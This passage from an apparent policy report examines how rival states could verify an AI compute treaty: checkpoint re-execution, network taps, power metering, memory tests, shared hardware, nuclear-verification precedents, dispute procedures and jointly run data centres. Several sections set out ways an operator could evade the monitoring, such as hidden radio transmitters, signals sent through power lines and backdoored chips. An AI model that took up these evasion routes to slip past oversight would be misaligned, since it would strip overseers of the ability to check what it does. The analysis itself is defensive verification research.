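Training takes weeks, so inspectors can repeat only short segments of it. The inspected state regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and hands over hashes of each checkpoint and of the data it used in between. The inspecting state later picks a checkpoint at random, and the trusted cluster trains from there to the next one. If the results match, the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the other. This check can expose lies about the training data or the number of training steps, but not a separate run that the state never declared.

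The computing and storage needed for checking depend on how often the state saves its work. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s train for 90 days. If they save a checkpoint every hour, re-running one segment takes 10,000 chip-hours, or more than four days on 100 chips. Saving every minute reduces that to less than two hours, but produces about 130,000 checkpoints. For a model with 500 billion parameters, the weights alone would fill 130,000 terabytes. At the price in the fingerprinting paper, €500 for a 28-terabyte disk, storing them would cost about €2.3 million. Continuing a training run also requires other saved numbers, which typically take up several times as much space as the weights. Even with these included, the disks would cost far less than the chips, which are worth $300 million.

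Rounding is a bigger obstacle than storage. Each training step builds on the one before, so a tiny rounding difference can grow. If the two states accept near matches, a cheater may be able to make small forbidden changes within the permitted margin.

Taps are also harder to use for monitoring training. To monitor a chatbot, inspectors can isolate a few hundred chips, because the chips that share a model are all inside that group. A large training run joins many such groups, so inspectors have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the much faster links inside it. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that some of Google's chip groups contain more than 9,000 processors. If inspectors tapped chip-to-chip traffic only between groups, a leading training run could finish inside one group without any of that traffic passing through a tap.

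Training across several data centres raises the same problem on a larger scale. Cankaya suggests treating each site as a separate unit and sampling the fibres between sites at random, so that the operator can't predict which fibre the inspecting state will check.

In the comments on the draft, Cankaya suggests checking models in use first and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. That order is awkward for a treaty that caps training runs, but checking models in use would still help. If inspectors can show that a group's chips spent nearly all their time answering users, those chips can't have done much training.

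### Where taps fit and what they cost

An H100 AI chip can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring chips, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in just over a second. Nobody can store all of that traffic, so taps deep inside a data centre would have to take random samples. Cankaya estimates the cost of tapping each part of the network as a share of the data centre's total cost.

| Position of the tap | What passes through | How much to record | Estimated cost |
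|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the building | Questions, answers, staff logins | Everything | About 0.01 per cent or less |
| Links to storage | Training data, models, checkpoints | Hashes of everything, if feasible | 0.3 to 0.5 per cent |
| Fibre links between groups of chips | Intermediate results | Random samples | 0.2 to 1.5 per cent |

Tapping traffic at the edge of a data centre is cheap because text takes up so little space. In Cankaya's example, 256 chips produce 385,000 tokens per second. Each token takes up 250 bytes, including packaging, so the group sends out less than one gigabit per second. A data centre with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits per second. Even if the real traffic were 100 times greater, the parts for the taps would cost $885,000, compared with $9.3 billion for Colossus 1, a data centre built by the AI company xAI. But no one has published a good breakdown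 of what crosses the edge of an AI data centre, and Cankaya lists this as an open question.

The inspected state also has to store its side of the record. The fingerprinting paper estimates that a year of answers from 100,000 chips would take up about 1.3 million terabytes, or €22.5 million worth of disks. The estimate assumes very wasteful storage in which every token is packaged separately.

Many links inside the racks are copper, and electrical signals are harder to split than light. Nvidia already connects 72 chips by copper in a single rack, and larger copper-connected systems are on the way. Tapping these links would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya expects it to take at least a year before production could start. As racks grow, optical taps will miss more of the traffic between chips.

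The draft aims for the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Cankaya's estimates for the taps mostly meet the 1 per cent goal, but Cankaya designed the system, and the estimates leave out guards, shielding and the sealed room.

The engineering firm Amodo Design has independently assessed the different types of tap. According to the draft, the assessment concentrates on reliability, delay and how much light a link can lose and still work. A splitter takes some of the receiver's light, and modern links are so fast that the receiver needs a strong signal. Amodo is still investigating whether splitters work in realistic conditions on links that change their signal 53 to 112 billion times per second. If they don't, taps inside the data centre will require more expensive equipment, and inspectors may have to rely on the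 edge alone.

Much of the engineering work remains to be done. The open-source project *Fides* summarises a progress report in which Amodo graded 17 engineering tasks that this approach needs. It lists only four as active, and most of the others had not started or were not on track.

### Power meters and memory tests

Sensors that measure power, heat or radio emissions can help detect computing that the taps miss, because a chip uses electricity even if its results never leave the building. Power readings show whether a server was working and may also indicate what kind of work it was doing. The draft describes a demonstration in which the researchers Hausenloy and Li gave an AI model readings of power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The model used them to estimate whether the chips were training another model and roughly how large that model was. Some of those readings normally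 come from the chip itself, so inspectors who don't trust the chip would have fewer readings to rely on.

Sensors can't identify a model or count its operations exactly. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 1 per cent metering error equals the power use of 1,000 chips, which could complete a training run above the EU's threshold in a year. Operators can also disguise training, so sensors are better at showing that chips were off than at showing what they did while on.

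Very detailed readings would expose the inspected state to the side-channel attacks described earlier. One answer is to send the readings to the trusted cluster and release only its verdict.

A memory test looks for hidden data on the servers. The inspecting state fills all the spare memory with random numbers, then asks for a few of them at unpredictable times. If the operator has overwritten some of the numbers with a secret model, the server can't supply them from its own memory. It could fetch them from another machine, but that takes one or two millionths of a second, around ten times longer than a read from its own memory. According to the draft, nobody seems to have demonstrated that a tester on the network can reliably detect this delay. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours, so inspectors couldn't do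 it often. Amodo has begun early experiments with this kind of test.

### Keeping secrets in

Even hashes can leak information. If each hash covers one packet with one token, there are only about 200,000 possibilities, so the inspecting state could hash them all and read the answers as they leave the building. The fingerprinting paper calculates that a single specialised chip could do this for a packet of almost seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. It recommends putting at least ten tokens in each packet or having each hash cover many packets. Unpredictable details in the packets, such as the exact time of the answer, would also make guessing much harder.

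The sealed room is a more serious risk, because the inspecting state's computer handles its rival's models and customer data in it. A leak of even a few bits could matter there, whereas on the data centre's ordinary cables the aim is only to stop large results from getting out. The draft suggests the whole trusted cluster could fit into three server racks, which would make it easier to guard closely. But every monitored data centre would need its own cluster, and each would be another place where secrets could escape. Sharing a few rooms between many sites would reduce that risk, but the sites would then have to send secret data to them.

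Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the room. They prove mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing the data behind it. The inspected state could produce them on its own machines, so no foreign computer would have to handle its secrets. But they are very slow to produce. One system took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. Inspectors need to check only a sample of requests, though, and the draft estimates that 100 chips could check about 11,000 a day on a model of that size. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.03 per cent of that day's requests broke the rules. The proofs also can't yet reproduce the way a chip rounds, so they don't give an exact match with the recorded output.

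### Keeping traffic on the cable

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out that the taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. The operator could get around them by hiding a radio transmitter in a server or sending signals through the building's power supply. An employee could also walk out with a disk that holds several terabytes.

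Inspectors don't have to block every hidden signal. At 1,000 bits per second, sending a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. According to the draft, getting hidden channels below roughly that speed is much more realistic than eliminating them. It recommends jamming radio signals and filtering the power lines first, because those could carry the most data. But most high-security power filters are made in small numbers and assembled largely by hand, and existing shielded rooms aren't suited to quick installation across many large data centres.

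The system therefore depends on a guarded building. The draft calls for continuous monitoring of the outside perimeter, the taps' cables, and everyone who enters or leaves, including which equipment they touch. It also calls for guards and inspectors from varied backgrounds who watch one another, since bribing a guard may be easier than defeating the electronics. Both states would have to inspect the splitters and one-way links at random and take some to a laboratory. The draft leaves open who would install the taps, how to power them securely, and where on its rival's territory the inspecting state would keep its equipment.

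## How can two states check each other without a neutral party?

A network tap needs only a few pieces of glass that both states trust. Equipment attached to the AI chips is harder to share because a guarantee processor and its enclosure must work for both states at once. Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to build such equipment when no third party can vouch for it.

### Five ways to share the equipment

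The 5 to 10 per cent figure in this table comes from Aarne and Petrie. The other entries on cost and disclosure are rough judgments.

| Design | Protection against a hidden weakness | Added cost | What each side must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review an existing open design | Reviewers have to notice the weakness | Low | Little, because the design is public |
| Design a new one together | Each side questions the other's choices | Years of joint work | Its methods of protecting chips |
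| Two processors that must agree | Each blocks the other's backdoors | Security rises from 5 to 10 per cent of the device's price | A shared specification |
| Enclosures nested inside each other | An intruder has to defeat both | A second enclosure, and harder cooling | Little beyond dimensions |
| Each bloc encloses the other's chips | The maker wants its enclosure to hold | Little | The chips' size, heat and connections |

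Reviewing an existing design is the quickest option, and Aarne and Petrie expect states to begin with something like it as a stopgap. It suits software and chip logic, where reviewers can prove some properties mathematically. Reviewers can prove little about the enclosure's wire mesh, so Aarne and Petrie think the states may need to design a new enclosure together. That could be awkward, because an engineer arguing for a finer mesh may have to explain which drill gets through the coarser one, and a government may not want its rival to know.

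Other countries can also trust the two-processor design, which locks the device if the processors' outputs differ, provided that the two blocs don't collude. The design gives less protection against sabotage, because one bloc could build processors that start giving wrong answers on a set date, locking its rival's chips. If both blocs draw their devices at random from a common pool, the saboteur would lock its own chips as well.

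Both blocs must also trust the enclosure around the component that compares the two outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. A state attacking its own chips knows the weak points of the layer it made, so only its rival's layer does much to stop it. The second layer also causes more false alarms, which would raise the daily loss in the earlier example of a 100,000-chip cluster from about three chips to between five and six.

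If each bloc encloses the other's chips, one layer of enclosure is enough to guard against cheating. American enclosures would surround Chinese chips, and the American makers would want the enclosures to be as strong as possible. A secret way to open them would be of little use to the United States, because the chips would be in guarded Chinese buildings. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider this approach promising for enclosures.

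They reject it for guarantee processors because the licensing function could contain a deliberate flaw. A guarantee processor accepts signed messages from outside and may control whether the chip runs, so the processor's maker could exploit such a flaw without entering the building.

The difference is one of degree, though, because an enclosure that can disable a chip might contain a hidden timer. To rule that out, the inspected state would want to take some enclosures apart, which would teach it how to defeat the rest.

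### Who approves the software

Both states' public keys would go into each guarantee processor during assembly, and each state would keep its own private key. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, a software update needs a signature from every approver on the list. Each update also expires, perhaps after three months, and the device locks if nobody has installed a newer version or extended the old one. Without an expiry date, a state could wait for its rival to install stricter rules and then keep the old ones itself.

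But a state that had secretly freed its own chips could refuse to sign anything new and let its rival's chips lock. Aarne and Petrie propose requiring fewer approvers to extend the current version than to approve a new one. With only two approvers, this means either state could extend the current version alone. It could then agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old version for a few of its data centres.

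Chips could report which version they are running, but a state might claim that the chips still on the old version had been lost in transit. The states could also lock each signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and would not approve two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. For two rivals, letting either one extend the current version still looks better, because inspectors have some chance of finding a few data centres on old rules, whereas a lockout could stop a whole country's AI services.

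A vote among more states would weaken the veto, but perhaps not for long. If a change needs seven votes out of ten, a state with four votes can block it alone. Aarne and Petrie expect the major powers to insist on enough votes to block changes alone.

### Thirty years of information barriers

Nuclear arms control has faced the same problem since the late 1980s. Before inspectors can count a warhead as dismantled under a treaty, they need to know that the object is a real warhead. They could check by measuring its radiation, but the measurement would also reveal secrets about its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement but displays only a pass or a fail.

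*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two requirements for a device that measures radiation from a nuclear warhead. Certification assures the host, which owns the warhead, that the device will leak nothing, even if it malfunctions. Authentication assures the inspector that the result comes from a true measurement and that the host has not added a hidden switch. These requirements conflict in practice because the inspector may want to examine the device afterwards, when it could still contain the host's secrets.

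Several governments and laboratories have tried to build an information barrier. For a joint initiative by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, American researchers used five computers to check six properties of a warhead. A later version ran on Windows XP. Britain and Norway, which began working together in 2007, published their hardware plans and software. Sandia National Laboratories compared each warhead with a recording from one known to be genuine, but somebody had to store the secret recording safely. Kütt and Glaser conclude that in thirty years no system has met both demands at once. The underlying difficulty, according to *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), is that a barrier shifts the problem to electronics that may themselves contain spyware or backdoors.

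Kütt and Glaser's solution was an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip and rebuilt its whole circuit. A machine this limited has little room for a hidden program. The processor's designers in the 1970s also couldn't have planned to sabotage a treaty device that didn't exist yet.

The researchers connected the computer to a radiation detector and tested two laboratory sources, one of which contained a little extra caesium. They measured each source 150 times, for two to three minutes each time, and the results were clearly distinct. They didn't test a warhead. Factories still make the 6502, so inspectors would have to confirm that a particular chip was old or matched the original design. The researchers suggest using X-ray microscopes for this.

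*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a barrier that uses an analogue circuit instead of digital processing, because inspectors can't yet fully examine a modern digital chip. The circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted-uranium fake, but someone has to change its parts to measure anything else.

An old processor such as the 6502 is far too slow to monitor a data centre. Even if it could hash one byte per clock cycle, which is very optimistic, it would take 12,500 of them to keep up with a single 100-gigabit link. But a 6502 could easily compare two short hashes. If each state's modern processor hashed its own output, a 6502 might check whether the hashes matched, and both states would find it much easier to trust than a modern processor.

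### What worked between the superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union had more success with underground nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited these to 150 kilotons, but the two sides argued for years over how to measure them. In 1988, each measured an explosion at the other's test site by placing a cable in a hole near the bomb. They calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable.

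The two countries agreed on detailed procedures in 1990. The visiting side brought two identical sets of instruments, and the host chose one for the measurement and could examine the other. The host could also fit equipment to the cables to block signals that might reveal the bomb's design. The same procedure would suit network taps and power meters. If the inspecting state rigged one of the two sets, there would be a 50 per cent chance that the host would keep that set for examination.

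*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three kinds of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Soviet (later US-Russian) arms limits, and test bans. The strongest widely used verification system of each kind had no known major failure. These systems all grew out of weaker ones, some of which missed serious violations. For example, the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

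That record is encouraging, but the arms limits worked partly because they avoided the hardest problem, which is analysing the secrets inside a warhead on a shared computer without revealing them. Each side counted the other's missiles and bombers instead, using satellites and fairly simple measurements on site. The closest equivalents for AI are counting chips and limiting the cables between them. Re-running a rival's secret model in a sealed room is more like analysing the warhead. That requires a device called an information barrier, and no one has got one to work to both sides' satisfaction.

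Nuclear inspectors have some advantages that inspectors of computing lack. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. A network of about 300 sensor stations also monitors the world for nuclear tests. A training run leaves no such trace. The chips look the same afterwards, and the owner can copy or delete the resulting file, so inspectors have to collect evidence during the run. The electronics are also far more complex, since an H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as a 6502 processor.

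Baker still thinks the main difficulties would be no worse than those the nuclear treaties overcame, if states first developed secure ways to check hardware and set up a limited system they could expand. The first condition is demanding, given how long work on information barriers has taken.

### A joint Chinese and Western proposal

On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen summit, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks. It draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could and couldn't do together on verification, then examines how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims.

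The paper presents oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary ways to check those claims. An agreement could therefore start with whichever is ready. Inspections fit most naturally under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and network taps and guarantee processors under infrastructure. The paper describes the methods as varying in maturity, and calls for more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

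Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. Two of them, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, had previously co-written *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which considered verification a suitable subject for joint work. Jointly built infrastructure could still contain backdoors, however.

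Each side could look for flaws in the hardware by attacking what the other has built. Aarne and Petrie propose regular authorised attacks on the production of guarantee processors, with rewards for groups that succeed, including intelligence agencies. The rewards would have to be large, because an agency that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it secret and use it later.

Interest in technical proof extends beyond the West. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong favours tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Dong adds that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Neither Dong nor Shih and colleagues speak for a government.

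### Fault or violation?

Even with equipment that both sides trust, some checks will fail for innocent reasons. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a state that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records, but this assumes that honest records never fail a check.

Suppose instead that technical faults make 0.1 per cent of all checks fail. An honest state would have about three failures in 3,200 checks, and the cheating state about six. If the two sides agreed to investigate only after eight failures, an honest state would face an investigation about 2 per cent of the time, and the cheating state only about 31 per cent. With 32,000 checks, an honest state would average 32 failures and the cheating state 64. A threshold of 48 would then lead to an investigation of the cheating state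 about 98 per cent of the time, and of an honest state less than 1 per cent.

More checks help only if the failures are independent. A software bug could make thousands of honest jobs fail together, so the states should repeat a failed job on different hardware. They can also look at other evidence. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so the states need not rely on an unclear result from one layer. If a hash doesn't match but the power records show nothing unusual, a fault becomes more likely, though not certain.

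### From a query to a challenge inspection

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, has a procedure for suspicious events. A state can ask another for an explanation and should get one within 48 hours. It can also request an inspection on the other's territory, which goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council approve. Open Nuclear Network (2024) examined how states might use or misuse the consultation and clarification stage. For example, a state could keep asking for explanations to harass its rival, or delay its answers while it cleaned up a site.

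A compute treaty could adapt these steps:

1. The trusted cluster repeats the failed check on different hardware, without either government making an accusation.
2. If it fails again, the inspecting state sends a private query. The inspected state has 48 hours to reply and must leave the equipment as it is.
3. Engineers from both states examine the records and the equipment together. If they remove any chips, each state tests some and a sealed set stays in reserve.
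4. If they can't agree on the cause, the inspecting state may demand a challenge inspection, including at a site that the other side never declared.

Two rivals have no council to vote on the last step, and if both had to agree, the inspected state would refuse. An inspection quota avoids this. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each a year, so neither had to prove its suspicions first. The limit also gives each state a reason not to waste inspections.

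These steps take time, which a disputed training run usually allows but an AI incident may not. US and Chinese experts cited in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government could have only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two countries have proposed a notification system for incidents that threaten national security. Queries about compute should probably go through a separate channel, so that a routine hash mismatch isn't mistaken for an emergency.

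Quick accusations can be wrong. In August 1997, American officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon in the Arctic. Seismologists placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site, and concluded that it was an earthquake. Physical evidence could settle that question, but two states checking each other's AI hardware may never learn why a packet was lost or a chip burnt out.

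A cheating state could produce a steady supply of small anomalies, each with a plausible excuse. The treaty could keep a running total of them for each state, much as nuclear inspectors keep track of material they can't account for. Each unexplained event would add the largest amount of computing it could have hidden. If 300 H100s went silent for a week, for example, the state's total would rise by about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the most those chips could have performed in that time. Once the total passed an agreed annual limit, such as 10^25 FLOP, the other side would gain an extra challenge inspection without having to prove fraud.

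Even when one state finds a violation, the other may dispute it. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by their treaty on intermediate-range weapons. Russia denied it, and after five years of argument the United States withdrew. A compute treaty could end the same way over a real violation or a mistaken one. Aarne and Petrie warn that if a treaty monitors chips without restricting them, its collapse would leave both states free to switch huge amounts of computing to forbidden work immediately.

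## Would jointly run or neutral-site computing centres be easier to verify?

The two states could rely less on data from the chips and more on control of the buildings that house them. Inspectors who can count the chips, watch the doors and see the power switch don't need a signed message from a chip to know that it is present. The table compares four ways to arrange this. The entries for joint and third-country centres are judgments, because the proposals discussed here describe such centres only briefly.

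| | National centres under foreign monitoring | Trusted cluster | Joint centre | Third-country centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Their present owners | The inspecting state | Both states | Both states |
| Who guards the building | The host, with foreign inspectors inside | The inspecting state inside, the inspected state outside | Both states | Both states, on the host's land |
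| Who can cut the power | The host | The inspected state | The host, and either state if it has its own switch | The host, and either state if it has its own switch |
| How secrets are kept | Limits on what inspectors see and take away | The inspected state checks everything that leaves | Separate areas for each state's work | Separate areas, plus protection from the host |
| What is left to the chip | Evidence of what it is doing | Correct results, from chips the inspecting state supplied | Little, if the treaty only caps total computing | Little, if the treaty only caps total computing |

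### Gathering the chips at home

The most detailed plan for the first arrangement comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft agreement forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored building. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one would gather chips in this way.

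Governments wouldn't have to own the chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country would submit a register of its chips, update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Scher and colleagues allow 120 days for the whole process. That looks optimistic, since their appendix allows two years to register all clusters of 16 to 100 chips. They expect to start monitoring sites with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day.

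Keeping chips at fewer sites greatly reduces the number of guards needed. A post staffed day and night takes about five people, so a site with ten posts needs 50. A country with a million chips would need 500 guards if it kept them at ten sites, but 50,000 if it spread them over 1,000. Those 1,000 sites would also outnumber the 700 or so declared nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors worldwide.

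Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing, using power readings, network measurements and re-execution. If these didn't give enough assurance, the draft agreement would require the owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep confirming that they stayed off. Checking that chips are off is much easier than checking how a working data centre uses them. At a busy site with 100,000 H100s, a small metering error can hide the power used by 1,000 chips. If the whole site were supposed to be off, those 1,000 chips would draw about a megawatt when the meter should read almost zero. Inspectors would also have to look for generators and hidden cables that bypass the meter.

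Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort, because the operator can cut the power to a whole building from a single point. But under a treaty between rivals, the operator answers to the inspected state. The draft agreement also mentions remote off-switches controlled by an executive council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The council would act by consensus, so either country could veto the shutdown of its own chips.

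Companies would have to reveal a great deal. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100s, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. This would apply even to a company training a fairly small model in its own building. The developer would first have to give the agreement's technical staff supervised access to all its code and data. Inspectors could remember what they saw, though they couldn't take away data or storage devices.

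Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies. They acknowledge that unequal treatment might seem unfair. A state would also know where to do forbidden work, since inspectors would have the least access to the sites where a government is best at keeping secrets.

The precedents cited for this plan support only part of it. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, but they work for an American regulator. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, foreign inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh or sometimes X-ray large vehicles as they left, but they couldn't enter the factories. Stationing foreign inspectors permanently inside a rival's most valuable data centres would go considerably further.

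### A small cluster for checking evidence

A trusted cluster, like the one in the sealed room described earlier, is much smaller and is used only to examine evidence or test finished models. In Baker and colleagues' version, one state controls the machines and the other controls the room around them.

The inspecting state supplies, secures and operates the chips and other equipment, so that it can trust the results. The inspected state controls the outer room. It can line the walls with a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals, and it decides which cables pass through. Its staff supervise the operators, check that the screens show only what they should, and make sure nobody leaves with a storage device.

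The inspected state also examines each result before it leaves the room. If the two sides agreed to release only a pass or fail result, nothing else may go out. Afterwards, the inspected state could remove or destroy any storage that held its secrets.

If the inspected state knows the test in advance, it may be able to compute the correct result itself. It can then check the message's content as well as its length, so less information can be hidden in the message.

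If only the inspecting state's computers do the checking, that state could program them to report a failure when it wants an excuse to leave the treaty. The inspected state might know that the result was false but be unable to convince anyone else. The sealed room in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* avoids this problem by holding computers from both states.

Another difficulty is that the cluster may need the same kind of chip as the original job. To re-run a Chinese job from Huawei's Ascend chips, American inspectors might have to put Ascend chips in the trusted cluster, and those chips might contain a backdoor that makes a false declaration look correct. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected state convert its code to run on the inspector's chips, but the results might then match only approximately, because different chips round numbers differently.

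The inspectors could also emulate an Ascend chip on their own computers. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computing as the original work, so one second of work could take nearly three hours on comparable hardware. That is practical only for tiny samples. For larger ones, the inspectors could use real Ascend chips with main processors and network equipment from suppliers they trust. They could also compare the chips' results with those of other hardware on suitable test cases.

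People are also a risk, since the inspecting state might bribe a guard to let a disk through. Baker and colleagues point out that states already accept this risk when they keep secrets in their own data centres, although a rival's staff don't normally work in those. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* doesn't address how to physically monitor the room where the checks take place, so the security of its scheme depends on someone else solving that problem.

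If the room is in the inspected state, that state's secrets never leave the country, but the inspecting state has to protect its machines inside a rival's building. Putting the room in the inspecting state makes those machines safer, but the inspected state's models then have to cross the border. Most states would probably prefer the first option, since a few racks of computers are easier to replace than a stolen model.

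### A large centre run by both states

In a joint centre, both states would guard the building and approve every job. Scher and Thiergart want early work on data centres that all parties trust to re-run declared jobs, and they call the necessary infrastructure "a tall order". Scher and colleagues' staged plan mentions pooled resources and shared research infrastructure but doesn't describe a joint training centre.

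The best argument for a jointly run or neutral-site centre is that a treaty could allow large training runs only there. National data centres would then have to show only that they weren't training large models, which is simpler than showing that each large run stayed within its limit. Scher and Thiergart propose slow connections between pods of chips, which could provide much of that evidence without revealing any code.

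At the joint centre itself, guards could enforce a cap without relying much on the chips themselves. Suppose the centre has 10,000 H100s and the cap is 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. Even at top speed, the chips would need 11.6 days to reach the cap, so the guards could count the chips and cut the power after that time. However, a run at 40 per cent of top speed would reach only 4 × 10^24 FLOP by then. Developers would need 29 days to use their full allowance at that speed, and to give them that time, the states would have to agree on how efficiently the chips were working. The states would also have to check that nobody brought back a partly trained model for a second run, and shorten the time limit if the chips could use a faster number format.

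Secrets would be harder to protect than in a trusted cluster. A metal shield around a few racks is fairly easy to build, but a centre with 10,000 H100s needs many pipes, power lines and maintenance workers. If the two states trained a shared model there, both could keep a copy and would have less to hide. If each trained its own, companies would have to bring their best methods into a building where a rival's staff work. They might train older or less ambitious models instead.

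Centralizing AI within one country, rather than in a joint or neutral centre, would also reduce the number of important sites. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of developing AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. The project would include one group to develop verification technology and seek international cooperation on standards, and another to plan for military threats, the theft of a model and a rival's own AGI. China would have no share in running the project, and its inspectors would have no right to enter without a separate agreement.

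### A centre in a third country

Neither rival would have the advantage of hosting a centre in a third country. Scher and Thiergart discuss building a mutually trusted data centre in a neutral country, though hardware backdoors would still be a concern and the collaboration could take years. The rivals would need to trust the host country less than they would a neutral inspector, because it could supply the land and electricity without seeing evidence or judging disputes. Both rivals would post their own guards inside.

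But the host could still cut the power, close its airspace or send the guards home. Its government might change, or it might depend on one of the rivals for trade or military protection. Its intelligence services would also have some of the world's most valuable AI models within reach. The rivals could reduce their dependence on one government by splitting the chips between two hosts, but they would then have to guard two buildings and worry about two governments.

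Scher and colleagues mention keeping chips in third countries as a way to discourage states from leaving the agreement. If a state withdrew, others could confiscate or destroy the chips it kept abroad. A government that fears losing access to its chips in a crisis would see this as a reason to keep them at home. A shared centre with American chips might also need an exemption from US export controls.

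### Seizure, sabotage and expulsion

Central sites are most dangerous when the agreement breaks down. If a state expelled the inspectors from a building with 100,000 H100s and ran the chips at 40 per cent of top speed, they would pass the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. The agreement's dispute procedure allows a state up to five days to explain suspicious activity, and in that time the chips could do 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the building had only slow connections between small groups of chips, the state would first have to rewire it, which would give its rival more time to react.

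The draft agreement requires a year's notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state would have to disable all its large clusters or move them abroad to a place the executive council approved. A state leaving to build superintelligence would probably ignore this requirement. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers are hard to make effective, and point to North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

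They therefore want the threat of force to back the agreement. As a last resort, a state with credible evidence of dangerous AI development could sabotage a project, seize its chips or attack the data centre. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Other parties would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack, but it seems unlikely that the United States or China would keep that promise after a strike on its own territory.

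Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals already have this kind of leverage over each other, because any state that tried to dominate through AI would risk sabotage, ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They want data centres built far from cities and more open to outside scrutiny. Scher and colleagues don't require remote sites, because they think most data centres could be shut down without much harm to people nearby.

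On this view, gathering chips in a few known places makes the treaty stronger, because a cheating state would have more to lose. But a country that kept all its chips at ten sites could lose a tenth of its AI capacity in one attack. A rival's air force could use the inspectors' register to find the chips. In a crisis unrelated to AI, each side might be tempted to strike first, or to move its chips before the other side struck. Moving them would break the agreement and could easily look like preparation for a secret training run.

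If a joint centre were on one rival's territory, the host could also seize the other's chips. At $30,000 each, 50,000 H100s are worth $1.5 billion, and the host might get any models stored there too. Two matching centres, one in each country, might deter seizure because each side would have chips to lose, but each side would also be able to seize the other's.

### Which work belongs at a shared site?

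Checking evidence is the task best suited to a shared site, because it needs few chips and only a short result has to leave the room. If the room is lost in a crisis, neither side gains much computing power.

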